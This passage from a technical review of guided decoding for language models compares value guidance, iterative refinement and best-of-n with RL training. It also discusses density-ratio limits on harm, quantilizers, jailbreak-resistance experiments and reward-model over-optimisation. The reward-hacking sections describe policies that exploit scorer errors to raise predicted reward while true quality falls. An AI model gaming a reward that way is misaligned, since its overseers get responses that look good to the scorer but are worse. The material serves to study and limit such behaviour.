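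Three results let us directly calculate the fraction of a trained policy's improvement that guidance recovers. The first is from Han and colleagues, who compared VAS with DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10. The other two are from Li and colleagues and cover the task on which they trained GRPO.

| Test and base model | Base | Guided | Trained | Guided gain as a share of trained gain |
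|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Llama-2 7B | 3.38 | 4.29 | 3.91 (DPO) | 172% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 (GRPO) | 135% |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 60.4 | 52.8 (GRPO) | 149% |

Only the MT-Bench result comes from a base-value step. One such step cannot score higher than the KL-penalised optimum, which full training at the same penalty aims for. Shares above 100% therefore mean that training stopped short of its optimum, or that the two methods differed in their rewards, penalties or computation. We cannot use such shares to judge how guidance compares with a thoroughly trained policy.

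The best evidence on conversation and summaries suggests that one base-value step can match or beat PPO and DPO as researchers applied them to 7-billion-parameter models in 2024. Mudgal and colleagues got less favourable results. Token-level guidance improved helpfulness only a little, and even blockwise guidance did worse than best-of-n.

For mathematics with a learned scorer, we cannot calculate the share of training's gain that one step recovers, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare Q♯ with a trained policy on those problems. We can make a rough estimate from GRPO's gain of 9.2 points on MATH with Qwen3-8B. If training could improve Llama 3.1 8B by the same amount, base-value guidance would recover about 15% of that gain and exponential-value guidance about 30%. The base models differ and the gains are within the noise, so the true shares could be very different.

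The evidence is thinnest for the systems that matter most in 2026. None of these studies compares guidance with a long reinforcement learning run on a model that reasons for thousands of tokens, and none tests guidance on agents that work for hours with tools. Zhou and colleagues guided models with 70 billion parameters but did not compare the results with those of a trained policy.

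## Do second and third steps help in experiments?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from recorded behaviour, without trying new actions. Most methods before 2021 repeated evaluation and improvement many times. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues tested whether a single step was enough in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). They estimated the values of the behaviour policy, which had produced the recordings, and improved on it once with a KL penalty. Guided decoding does the same with a language model as the behaviour policy.

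They compared this with two repeated versions of the same update. The first runs several rounds and trains the values and the policy to convergence in each. The second alternates small updates to the two, as most earlier methods did. The table gives average scores for three simulated robots that learn to run, walk or hop, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Source of the recordings | One step | Several full rounds | Alternating updates |
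|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Partly trained policy and expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random moves | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

One step did better than several when the recordings came from a reasonably good policy, and worse when they came from random moves. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, proposed a one-step method as a baseline that iterative methods ought to beat, but found it competitive with them on part of the same benchmark.

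### How repetition amplifies errors

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the failures of repeated steps partly to distribution shift. The recordings show what happens under the behaviour policy, so they contain little information about a policy that acts very differently. To measure this, they trained new value networks from scratch for policies at various stages of the iterative method. The networks' errors tended to be larger for policies with a higher KL divergence from the behaviour policy.

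After a small first step, the new policy is easy to evaluate, but its values are about as useful for a second step as the old ones. After a large first step, new values could add more, but they can't be estimated accurately from the data.

The other cause is repeated exploitation of the same errors. Suppose that the value network makes an error ε(s) at each state, and that this error stays the same from round to round because the data do. The predicted value of a policy π is then

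V̂_π(s) = V_π(s) + E_π Σ_t ε(s_t)

Errors in the value network's estimates act like a second reward. Each round of policy improvement moves the policy towards states that the network overrates, and the next evaluation spreads the inflated values to the states that lead there. After one step the damage is limited, because the values still describe the behaviour policy, which mostly visits states that the data cover well.

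In a small grid world, one state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give noisy rewards that average −0.5. With 100 recorded paths, a few of the bad states look good by chance. The first improvement step produced the best policy, and later steps moved the policy towards these overrated states.

Repeated steps spread correct information as well as errors, so they can beat a single step when the data cover the states well and the behaviour policy rarely reaches the rewards. In a second version of the grid world, which had both properties, several steps did far better than one. For one of the robots, Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random recordings with recordings of the partly trained policy. One step overtook several once a small share of the recordings came from the partly trained policy.

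A language model is more like the partly trained robot than the random one, and this similarity favours a single step. But developers of guided decoding, unlike offline learners, can sample new responses from the guided policy and score them, which reduces both distribution shift and the reuse of chance errors. New data do not correct a faulty reward model, whose errors stay the same in every round and so correspond to ε.

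### Retraining the scorer on guided responses

Iterative Value Refinement, the method that Liu and colleagues present in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, collects such data. It works as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each training prompt from the base policy and score them with a reward model.
2. Train a scorer to predict the final reward from every prefix.
3. Sample four new responses per prompt from the policy that this scorer guides, at λ = 2.
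4. Retrain the scorer on the new responses.

The main experiments stop after two rounds. The scorer has 1 billion parameters. It guides a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for summaries of Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for conversations. At test time, a beam search keeps several unfinished responses, samples several continuations of each, and retains those with the highest predicted values.

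For summaries, the average reward rose from 3.2 for the base policy to 4.25 after one round and 4.3 after two, so the second round added about a twentieth as much as the first. Sampling four responses per prompt in the first round mattered more than adding a second round. FUDGE, which represents ordinary one-round training in this comparison, reached 4.05.

The second round helped more in conversations. The average reward was about 2.82 after one round, 3.1 after two and 3.15 after three, while FUDGE reached about 2.7. Collecting more responses from the base policy would probably not have produced the same gain, because going from four to five per prompt in the first round brought only a small improvement. The gain seems to come from training on the guided policy's responses. These may have made the scorer more accurate on prefixes that guidance reaches, which was also the purpose of the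 second data round for Q♯. Or the change of target may have helped, because the second scorer predicts the rewards of the guided policy instead of the base policy.

GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's responses to the base policy's in 77.5% of conversations, compared with 72.5% for DPO, 68.5% for VAS and 64.9% for FUDGE. Without a win rate for the one-round version, we cannot tell how much of the 12.6-point lead over FUDGE comes from the second round rather than from the extra samples.

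#### Two descriptions of the same method

The paper's equation keeps reweighting the original model, but its algorithm box replaces the base policy with the guided policy after each round.

The equation implies the scheme with a fixed reference and reward-only values, in which the second scorer replaces the first. The box implies mirror descent, in which the second scorer adds to the first, so the sampler has to keep both. The algorithm returns a single scorer, which fits the equation better.

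The beam search complicates both readings because it ranks continuations by value alone. The base model affects the result only through the continuations it proposes, and λ is not used. The average rewards of 3.1 and 4.3 are therefore evidence about better scorers for search, not about either sampling rule.

The theoretical case for the second round is also loose. In 2025, Liu and colleagues based it on a formal assumption about how well the training responses cover the optimal policy's responses. The 2026 version gives an informal argument instead.

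#### Resistance to jailbreaks

Liu and colleagues also trained scorers on 4,800 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get harmful answers out of a model, and tested them on 200 more. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a variant of Llama 3 without its safety training. A separate classifier judged whether each response was safe.

| Model | No guidance | Scorer from the safety-trained model | Scorer from the variant |
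|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained | 92.9% | 96.1% | 97.5% |
| Variant without safety training | 65.3% | 81.0% | 86.2% |

Guidance closed about three quarters of the gap between the two unguided models, which is a large gain for a model with frozen weights. However, the guided variant still gave unsafe responses about twice as often as the unguided safety-trained model.

The variant's own scorer worked best on the variant, which fits the theory that a scorer should describe the policy it guides. It also did slightly better on the safety-trained model, by 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the variant's responses are more diverse and therefore more informative, but on 200 prompts that difference is about three responses.

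### A stack of value functions

*Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a mirror descent method called Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO). Each round trains a new scorer on responses from the latest guided policy and adds it, with its own weight, to the previous scorers.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method approaches the highest possible reward if three conditions hold. The scorer network must be able to represent the true values, the rewards must have a known limit, and the base policy must give enough probability to everything the best policy does. Let C be the largest factor by which the best policy makes a choice at some prefix more often than the base policy does. For rewards between 0 and 1 and H decisions per response, the shortfall after T rounds is at most

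2H · √(log T · log C / T) + an error from learning the values

The second term shrinks as the number of training responses per round grows. The guarantee applies to the best policy from any round, which may not be the last one.

This theorem gives no useful estimate of the shortfall after only a few rounds. If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, C can be 100. With that C and 10 decisions, the first term is 26 after three rounds and takes about 18,000 rounds to fall below 1, the largest possible shortfall. The paper also proves that IRO can match best-of-n with exponentially fewer tokens, but only if the weighted sum of scorers equals the optimal value. A single scorer equal to the optimal value would have the same advantage.

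In the main experiment, scorers with 7 billion parameters guided two Llama 3 models in blocks of 16 tokens. The program used a beam search, as the previous method did, but the reward model chose among the finished responses. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own responses. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's preference for longer responses.

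| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 30.7% | 43.1% |
| Best-of-16 | 39.6% | 47.5% |
| IRO, one scorer | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| IRO, two scorers | 42.2% | 49.8% |
| IRO, three scorers | 43.1% | 49.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 43.8% for the 8B model. The first round supplied 83% of the total gain for the 8B model and 88% for the 70B model. Each later round added between 0.02 and 1.1 points, while the standard error of such a win rate can be as large as 1.7 points.

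But most of the first round's gain does not require a scorer for unfinished text. Best-of-16 generates as many candidates as the first round, chooses among them with the same reward model, and gains 8.9 points on the 8B model. The first scorer adds 1.5 points to that, and the next two together add 2.1. If we count only what value guidance adds to best-of-n, the later rounds together contributed more than the first on the 8B model and about half as much as the first on the 70B model.

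An extra scorer matters only if it ranks the candidates differently from the earlier ones, so the later gains do not come from stronger guidance. Zhang and colleagues leave the base probability out of the ranking because the base model has already sampled the candidates. Without that term, multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the ranking. They gave the three scorers weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4. If the scores have similar ranges, the base policy's values still make up more than half of the total in the third round, so the small improvement in the responses is unsurprising.

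More training data could also explain some of the improvement, because each new scorer starts from the previous one's weights and trains on additional responses. In a 200-prompt test of the first round alone, increasing the training set from 1,024 to 8,192 examples raised the win rate against best-of-16 from 48.6% to 59.9%. Isolating the effect of repetition would require training a single scorer on as much data from the base policy as all three rounds use in total. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison.

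Zhang and colleagues' experiments on Reddit summaries suggest that later rounds partly correct a poor first scorer. The first scorer did relatively badly when the search considered more candidates, which gave it more chances to choose an overrated one. The researchers attribute this to limited training data, and the later scorers largely removed the problem.

### Repeated revision in words

A language model can also revise its answers in response to written criticism. In *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) sample five responses to a prompt and score them with a reward model. The language model then explains why the best response is better than the worst, turns the explanation into suggestions and writes five new responses. The process repeats, and the program returns the response with the highest reward from any step.

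This resembles policy iteration because each step starts from the results of the last. However, the program doesn't estimate values for unfinished text, so the improvement theorem does not apply. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward of the new responses fell with each step. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must already follow instructions well to benefit from the method.

For the larger models, the first step increased reward the most. Li and colleagues used two steps in their main tests. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, two steps raised the win rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 44.1% to 69.7%. Training the same Llama model with DPO, using the same reward model, gave a win rate of 50.4%.

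Later steps were still a better use of computation than sampling more responses at once. Two steps produce 15 responses in total, including the initial five. The best of these beat the best of 30 independent responses in 65% of comparisons and the best of 60 in 58%. Four steps with five responses each reached about the same reward as two steps with 15 each, but used 25 responses in total instead of 45.

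### Starting from a better policy

A developer can start from a trained policy and test whether one more step improves it. PPO makes this convenient because it trains a value network alongside the policy, though developers usually discard the network after training. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu and colleagues kept it and used it to guide a tree search from the PPO policy. The network's values include PPO's KL penalty, so they estimate how well the trained policy does on the objective that PPO optimises.

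| Task | PPO policy | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations of negative prompts | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Negative continuations of positive prompts | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Worst toxicity in 25 samples (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Question answering with generated background knowledge | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Reward for helpful and harmless conversation | 1.718 | 1.753 |

PPO left much room for improvement in the first three tasks. When Liu and colleagues extended PPO training for the sentiment tasks, the policy still met the target less often than the original policy did with search. In conversation, however, search barely raised the reward, and human judges preferred the responses it produced by only 5 points.

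The search does more than one improvement step, because it runs up to 50 simulations for each token and revises its estimates as it looks further ahead. A simpler method scored the policy's most likely next tokens with the value network and sampled in proportion to those scores. In conversation, this method cut the average reward from 1.72 to 0.89. It ignores the policy's own probabilities once it has chosen the candidates, so the drop in reward is not a fair test of the guided decoding rule. The result does show that a value network from PPO can be too crude to choose tokens by itself.

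Transfer Q* instead uses a better policy's completions to guide the original model. It did badly against GenARM and on general instructions in the independent tests described earlier. But Xu and colleagues cut the completions short, so their result is weak evidence of how well accurate values from a better policy would work.

### Why the gains shrink

Smaller gains in later rounds don't prove that one step already comes close to the best policy, as it did in the three-token example. Gains would also shrink if the best policy were still far away.

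Each step can gain less than the one before, even when the steps are exact and rewards have no upper limit. The simplest example is choosing among whole responses. Suppose each round draws four responses from the latest policy and keeps the best. The second round is then equivalent to choosing the best of 16 responses from the base policy, and the third to choosing the best of 64. If the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, the average reward rises by 1.03 standard deviations in the first round, 0.74 in the second and 0.58 in the third.

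Errors in the scorer can also cause a plateau. If each new network makes much the same mistakes as the last, the policy stops improving wherever those mistakes outweigh the remaining differences in value. But a plateau alone does not show that the scorer has reached this limit. In the PPO experiments, training had slowed or stalled while a search with the same value network could still raise the success rate by 34 points.

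Results from two or three rounds also don't rule out a large gain in a later round. In Li and Bertsekas's three-state example, the first step gained nothing and the second found the best sequence. Tasks in which an early choice helps only if several skilled choices follow it could behave the same way, but none of these experiments tests a long task of that kind.

Liu and colleagues measure the gains from individual rounds of value refinement by the same reward that the scorer learned to predict, so part of each gain may be over-optimisation of a flawed reward model. The win rates for IRO come from a separate judge and are better evidence of real improvement, but the later gains are the hardest to distinguish from noise.

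The experiments support stopping after one or two rounds when the alternative is another round of the same method with the same model and reward. None of them measures the KL-penalised optimum, so they cannot show how far the resulting policy is from it.

### Training the model to imitate its guided self

A developer can train the language model to reproduce the guided responses instead of keeping a stack of scorers. The trained model becomes the new base policy, which is guided again in the next round. This is expert iteration, in which a fast network learns to imitate a slow search, the expert. AlphaGo Zero learned this way. If the imitation is perfect, each round has the same effect as making the guided policy the new reference.

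BOND, a 2024 method from Google DeepMind, applies the idea to best-of-n. It trains a model to match the distribution of its own best-of-n responses, then repeats the process from the improved model. With perfect imitation, three rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-64 but draw only four responses per prompt in each round. By the bound quoted earlier, the divergence from the original model can grow from 0.6 nats after one round to 3.2 after three. As with exact exponential guidance, repetition here is a more efficient way to take a larger step of the same kind.

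Training can also prepare the base model for the improvement step that will follow it, which is the aim of Compute Aligned Training, a proposal from April 2026. The best base model for this purpose is not always the one that performs best without guidance. Suppose that the reward is 0 or 1 and that exact exponential values guide the model at λ = 5. If the base policy solves a problem with probability p, the guided policy solves it with probability

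p · e^5 / (1 − p + p · e^5)

Raising p from 1% to 2% on a hard problem lifts the guided success rate from 60% to 75%. Raising it from 50% to 51% on an easier one adds only 0.03 percentage points, because the guided success rate is already 99.3%. Ordinary training on the average reward gives these two improvements equal weight, while training for the guided result would give far more weight to the harder problem.

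### The cost of another round

The methods differ in whether they pay for an extra round once, during training, or every time the model answers a prompt.

| Way to add a round | Extra training | Extra work per response |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the scorer | New responses and one scorer | None |
| Add a scorer to the stack | New responses and one scorer | One more score per candidate |
| Run rollouts inside rollouts | None | Multiplied by about the number of candidates times the response length |
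| Criticise and revise | None | A critique, suggestions and several new responses |
| Imitate the guided policy | Guided responses and retraining of the language model | None |

Liu and colleagues report that, for a single batch, training their two-round method takes eight times as much compute as FUDGE or VAS and half as much as DPO. Using four responses per prompt in each of the two rounds would account for the factor of eight. The summarisation results suggest using that compute for more responses in the first round before adding a second, while the conversation results favour the second round.

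With 50 simulations per token, the tree search from a PPO policy takes up to 100 times as much computation during use as ordinary sampling, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this. For the method based on written criticism, Li and colleagues estimate 9.3 × 10^15 operations per prompt, compared with 7.3 × 10^19 for training the 70-billion-parameter model once with DPO. By these estimates, repeated revision uses less computation than training for a developer with a few hundred prompts, but more after about 7,800 prompts.

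## How does the base model limit both the gain and the harm?

Guided decoding can only reweight responses the base policy could already write. With exact base values and rewards in a range of width R, the density ratio (how many times as likely a response becomes) is at most exp(λR). Errors in learned values loosen this limit. The KL-penalised optimum has the same limit. For rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 10, it is e^10, or about 22,000. If the base policy writes a correct proof or a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, the guided policy writes it at most about 2% of the time.

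### Rare successes

When the reward is 0 or 1, the KL-penalised optimum turns a base success rate of p into p · e^λ / (1 − p + p · e^λ). At λ = 10, a base success rate of 0.01 rises to 0.996, but a rate of 0.000001 rises to only 0.02. Raising the lower rate to one half requires λ = log(1/p), or about 13.8.

One step with base values can do much worse on such prompts. Suppose one token leaves a success chance of 0.000002 and another 0.000001. At λ = 10, the optimum favours the better token by a factor of 1.02 and base-value guidance by a factor of only 1.00001. If every token changes the chance of success by much less than 1/λ, the one-step policy succeeds with probability of about

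(1 − e^(−2λp)) / (1 − e^(−2λ))

The table compares the methods at λ = 10, with best-of-n set to the same maximum density ratio.

| Base success p | KL-penalised optimum | One base-value step, gradual changes | Best-of-22,026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.89 |
| 0.000001 | 0.022 | 0.00002 | 0.022 |

If a single token settles the outcome, one step is exactly optimal and the gap disappears.

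Best-of-n can return a response only if it is among the n draws, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. The chance of success rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is at most np. The KL bound quoted earlier is 9.0 nats for n = 22,026, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a tighter bound. If no two responses tie, the best of n beats a new response from the base model n/(n + 1) of the time. That is 80% at n = 4 and 94% at n = 16, so most of the improvement in win rate comes from the first few draws.

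### Coverage and the cost of search

Coverage is how much probability the base policy already gives to a better policy's responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures it by the density ratio of the better policy to the base policy, averaged over the better policy's responses, so a low number means good coverage. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) uses the largest density ratio instead. If the better policy is the base policy conditional on success, both numbers equal 1/p, where p is the base policy's probability of success.

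A base policy can have good coverage at every token but poor coverage of whole responses, because density ratios multiply along a response. If success requires 20 correct choices in a row and the base policy gets each one right half the time, sampling whole responses takes about a million attempts per success. Strong tokenwise guidance by exact exponential values needs only about 40 candidate tokens. This guidance shortens the search but doesn't reduce the drift, because the policy that always succeeds diverges from the base policy by 20 · log 2 = 13.9 nats whichever method finds the responses.

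The saving also depends on already knowing the values. If promising prefixes look like any others until the response is complete, a scorer has nothing to learn from before the first success, and finding that success takes about a million responses from the base model.

Foster and colleagues prove a general version of this limit for policies in which only a final linear layer is trainable. Any algorithm that requests rewards for only a small share of the possible responses needs more samples as the coverage coefficient grows, up to a ceiling exponential in 1/η. In their construction, one hidden response earns a high reward, but the base policy rarely writes it. An algorithm can either keep sampling from the base policy until that response appears or guess which policy favours it, which takes a number of guesses exponential in the number of parameters.

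Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many base responses but requests rewards only for pairs that differ in ways the earlier data do not cover. The number of reward requests then doesn't depend on coverage, although the number of samples still does. This helps when rewards come from human judges or slow proof checkers. They also prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that no method that explores only with policies from the trainable family can match this efficiency. Extra computation during sampling therefore provably helps in this setting.

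A second algorithm works backwards from the last choice. The amount of computation it needs depends on the largest density ratio at any single choice instead of over the whole response, so it can need exponentially less. But it assumes that the optimal policy has a simple linear form at every token, and Foster and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

### Does long reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

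Researchers disagree about whether training with a correctness check teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same, training has mainly moved probability towards solutions that the base model could already find.

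Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises their study as showing that standard training often improved pass@1 but did not raise pass@k at large k, and sometimes lowered it. *AGPO* (2026) takes the same view and describes trained models that can no longer solve some problems the base model could.

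Exact policy improvement can't cause this loss. The improvement theorem applies to each prompt separately, so neither the chance of success nor pass@k falls on any prompt. A trained network can lose solutions because it uses the same weights for every prompt and trains on only a few sampled answers to each.

The replies from 2026 report that training can expand the set of problems a model can solve, within limits. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, both on a mathematics validation set and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, the model increasingly lost the ability to solve other problems, which offset the gain. Training only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong also raised pass@256 above the base model's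 on difficult benchmarks.

That last result is surprising if a model learns only from its correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that standard training has no successful reasoning to reinforce on problems where no sampled answer is correct, and proposes a curriculum to get past this obstacle. A possible explanation for the conflict is that penalising wrong answers moves probability towards other answers, some of which are right.

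The August 2026 overview *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* concludes that the answer depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It cites ProRL, a 2025 project in which prolonged training kept expanding the set of solvable problems on some difficult coding tasks but plateaued on others.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as beyond the base model. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance fails them all 97% of the time. A zero on pass@256 therefore doesn't mean the base model gives the solution zero probability. Language models normally give every token some probability, so the rule that training can't reach outputs with zero probability under the base model excludes almost nothing.

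In practice, the effect of guided decoding depends on how large a density ratio it can reach. Two exact rounds at λ = 10, with the second starting from the policy produced by the first, multiply the odds of success by e^20, which raises a one-in-a-million chance to 99.8%. A single round at λ = 20 has the same target policy, but reaching it requires accurate values for successes that the base policy almost never produces. Long training can find successes along the way and carry over methods learned on easier problems. The evidence from 2026 supports the view that long training can lead a model to solve some problems that the base model almost never solves, which one step at moderate strength can't do.

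### The same ratio limits harm

The improvement theorem protects only the reward that the scorer predicts. Let c(y) be the cost of a response by some other measure, which the designer may never have written down, and suppose that it is never negative. If a policy π makes no response more than M times as likely as the base policy does, then

E_π[c(y)] ≤ M · E_ref[c(y)]

because each response's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of M. Nobody needs to know c for the bound to hold.

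Jessica Taylor based a proposal for safer AI agents on this bound. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Its density ratio is at most 1/q. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same cost guarantee has higher expected utility. For guided decoding with rewards between 0 and 1, a maximum ratio of 10 corresponds to λ = 2.3.

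*Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model under a suitable condition. If its classifier were exact, FUDGE would be such a quantilizer, with q equal to the base policy's success rate p.

This example also shows why the limits on gain and harm are hard to separate. If the base policy solves a task with probability p, a policy that always solves it must make successful responses 1/p times as likely on average. Unmeasured harm can then grow by at most the same factor, which is 3 for a task that the base policy solves a third of the time and a million for one that it solves once in a million attempts.

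#### Repetition multiplies the ratio

If each round of exponential guidance starts from the last guided policy, the limit on the ratio after k rounds is exp(kλR). With λ = 2.3 and R = 1, the limit rises from about 10 after one round to about 1,000 after three. Soft policy iteration keeps the original base policy as its reference, so the ratio stays within exp(λR) in every round.

Choosing repeatedly within a response can also multiply the increase in its probability. Best-of-8 on whole responses can make a response up to 8 times as likely as it is under the base model, while a program that keeps the best of 8 blocks ten times can make it up to 8^10, or about a billion, times as likely. When exact values guide the choices at a finite λ, the limit doesn't depend on the number of choices.

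#### How much protection this gives

A ratio of e^10 protects only against very rare harms. If one base response in a billion is dangerous, at most 1 in 45,000 guided responses is. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Even the first case may be unacceptable for a service that writes 10 million responses a day, since it allows up to about 220 dangerous ones.

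Guidance makes responses that score below the prompt's base value less likely, so it can make a harmful response more likely only if the reward model rates it above average. At λ = 10, a harmful response that scores 0.5 above the base value can become at most e^5 (about 148) times as likely.

All of this assumes that people have reason to trust the base policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. A language model has learned from large amounts of human text, some of it harmful, so its distribution may include many harmful outputs. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

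Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward differed from the intended one. In one task, a robot meant to hop forward was rewarded for leaning forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored high on the stated reward but low on the intended one in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it on the intended reward. However, a quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse in the other two. Limiting optimisation prevented the worst outcomes in these tasks but often lost the gain over imitation.

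*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation as a general safety measure because the method restricts an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where the reward is right. The paper argues that the loss of performance would probably outweigh the benefit.

### Why a KL limit can fail

A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a limit on the density ratio, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose the base policy writes a response with probability 10^-20, and a new policy writes it 1% of the time and otherwise copies the base policy. The response is 10^18 times as likely under the new policy, but the divergence is only 0.40 nats.

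This matters if a reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. If it gives that response a score of 1,000 by mistake, the new policy gains 10 points of average reward with almost no increase in KL divergence, without being any more useful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is light if large errors become rare fast enough and heavy otherwise. With a light tail, relaxing the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true utility, but with a heavy tail, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base model.

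The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, so their theorem is a warning about future rewards more than an explanation of present failures. A designer can also cap the reward, which restores the limit of exp(λR) on the density ratio. But errors within the allowed range remain, and they are enough to cause over-optimisation.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

A small calculation shows the usual pattern. Suppose 90% of base responses are ordinary, with scored and true rewards both equal to 0. Another 9.9% are good, with a scored reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 1. The remaining 0.1% exploit an error in the reward model, with a scored reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The policy chooses among whole responses, so one step is exactly optimal for the scored reward.

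| λ | Scored reward | True reward | Share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 36% |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 80% |

The scored reward always rises, as the theory guarantees. The true reward peaks near λ = 8 and then falls, because the exploits were too rare to matter until guidance made them common.

Gao and colleagues measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To make the true reward measurable, they let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the result, the gold reward at first rises like the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve for reinforcement learning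 as

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), with d = √KL

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The same curve fits methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model. It peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the base model's level at d = exp(α/β). A model therefore loses its whole gain at e², or about 7.4, times the KL divergence of the peak.

#### Best-of-n with imperfect rewards

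Huang and colleagues explain the decline for best-of-n. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on base responses. Selection makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the base model, so this error can reach ε√n on the selected responses. With ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, it can span the whole reward range from 0 to 1. Increasing n provides better responses to choose from but also allows larger errors, so an intermediate n works best.

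Huang and colleagues prove that this loss has a lower bound that depends on coverage. For any algorithm, some combination of true reward and reward model leaves it at least ¼ · ε√C below the better policy, where C is that policy's coverage coefficient. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the loss in such a case is at least 0.25, however much computation the algorithm uses.

They also propose a more cautious sampler. It weights each response in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to responses below the threshold, so the density ratio grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. They compared this sampler with best-of-8,192 on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), using Phi-3-Mini, a small 2024 model, as the base policy. The table shows the percentage lift in accuracy over the base policy.

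| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Only the first difference is large compared with the reported uncertainty of about 1 point. With the weakest reward model, drawing thousands of extra samples led to worse answers than taking a single unselected sample. The cautious sampler avoided that loss but gained almost nothing, and using a better reward model mattered far more than the choice of sampler. The comparison also favours the cautious sampler, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but kept n fixed for best-of-n.

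#### Finding the point to stop

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies when to stop strengthening selection. It proves that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The true reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The abstract calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

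With exponential weighting of whole responses, the rate at which the true reward changes with λ equals the covariance between true and scored reward under the current policy. Guidance should therefore get stronger only while that covariance is positive. Estimating the covariance requires trusted judges to grade a sample of guided responses.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the scored reward misleading only for its highest-scoring responses. Even when this affected just the top 5%, choosing the weighting to suit the true reward gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n when n was 50 or more. In a second test, they trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with 25% of the labels wrong in some runs. Several runs showed the rise and fall, and in others the scored reward was so misleading that the unguided base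 policy was the best choice.

#### Changing the reward instead

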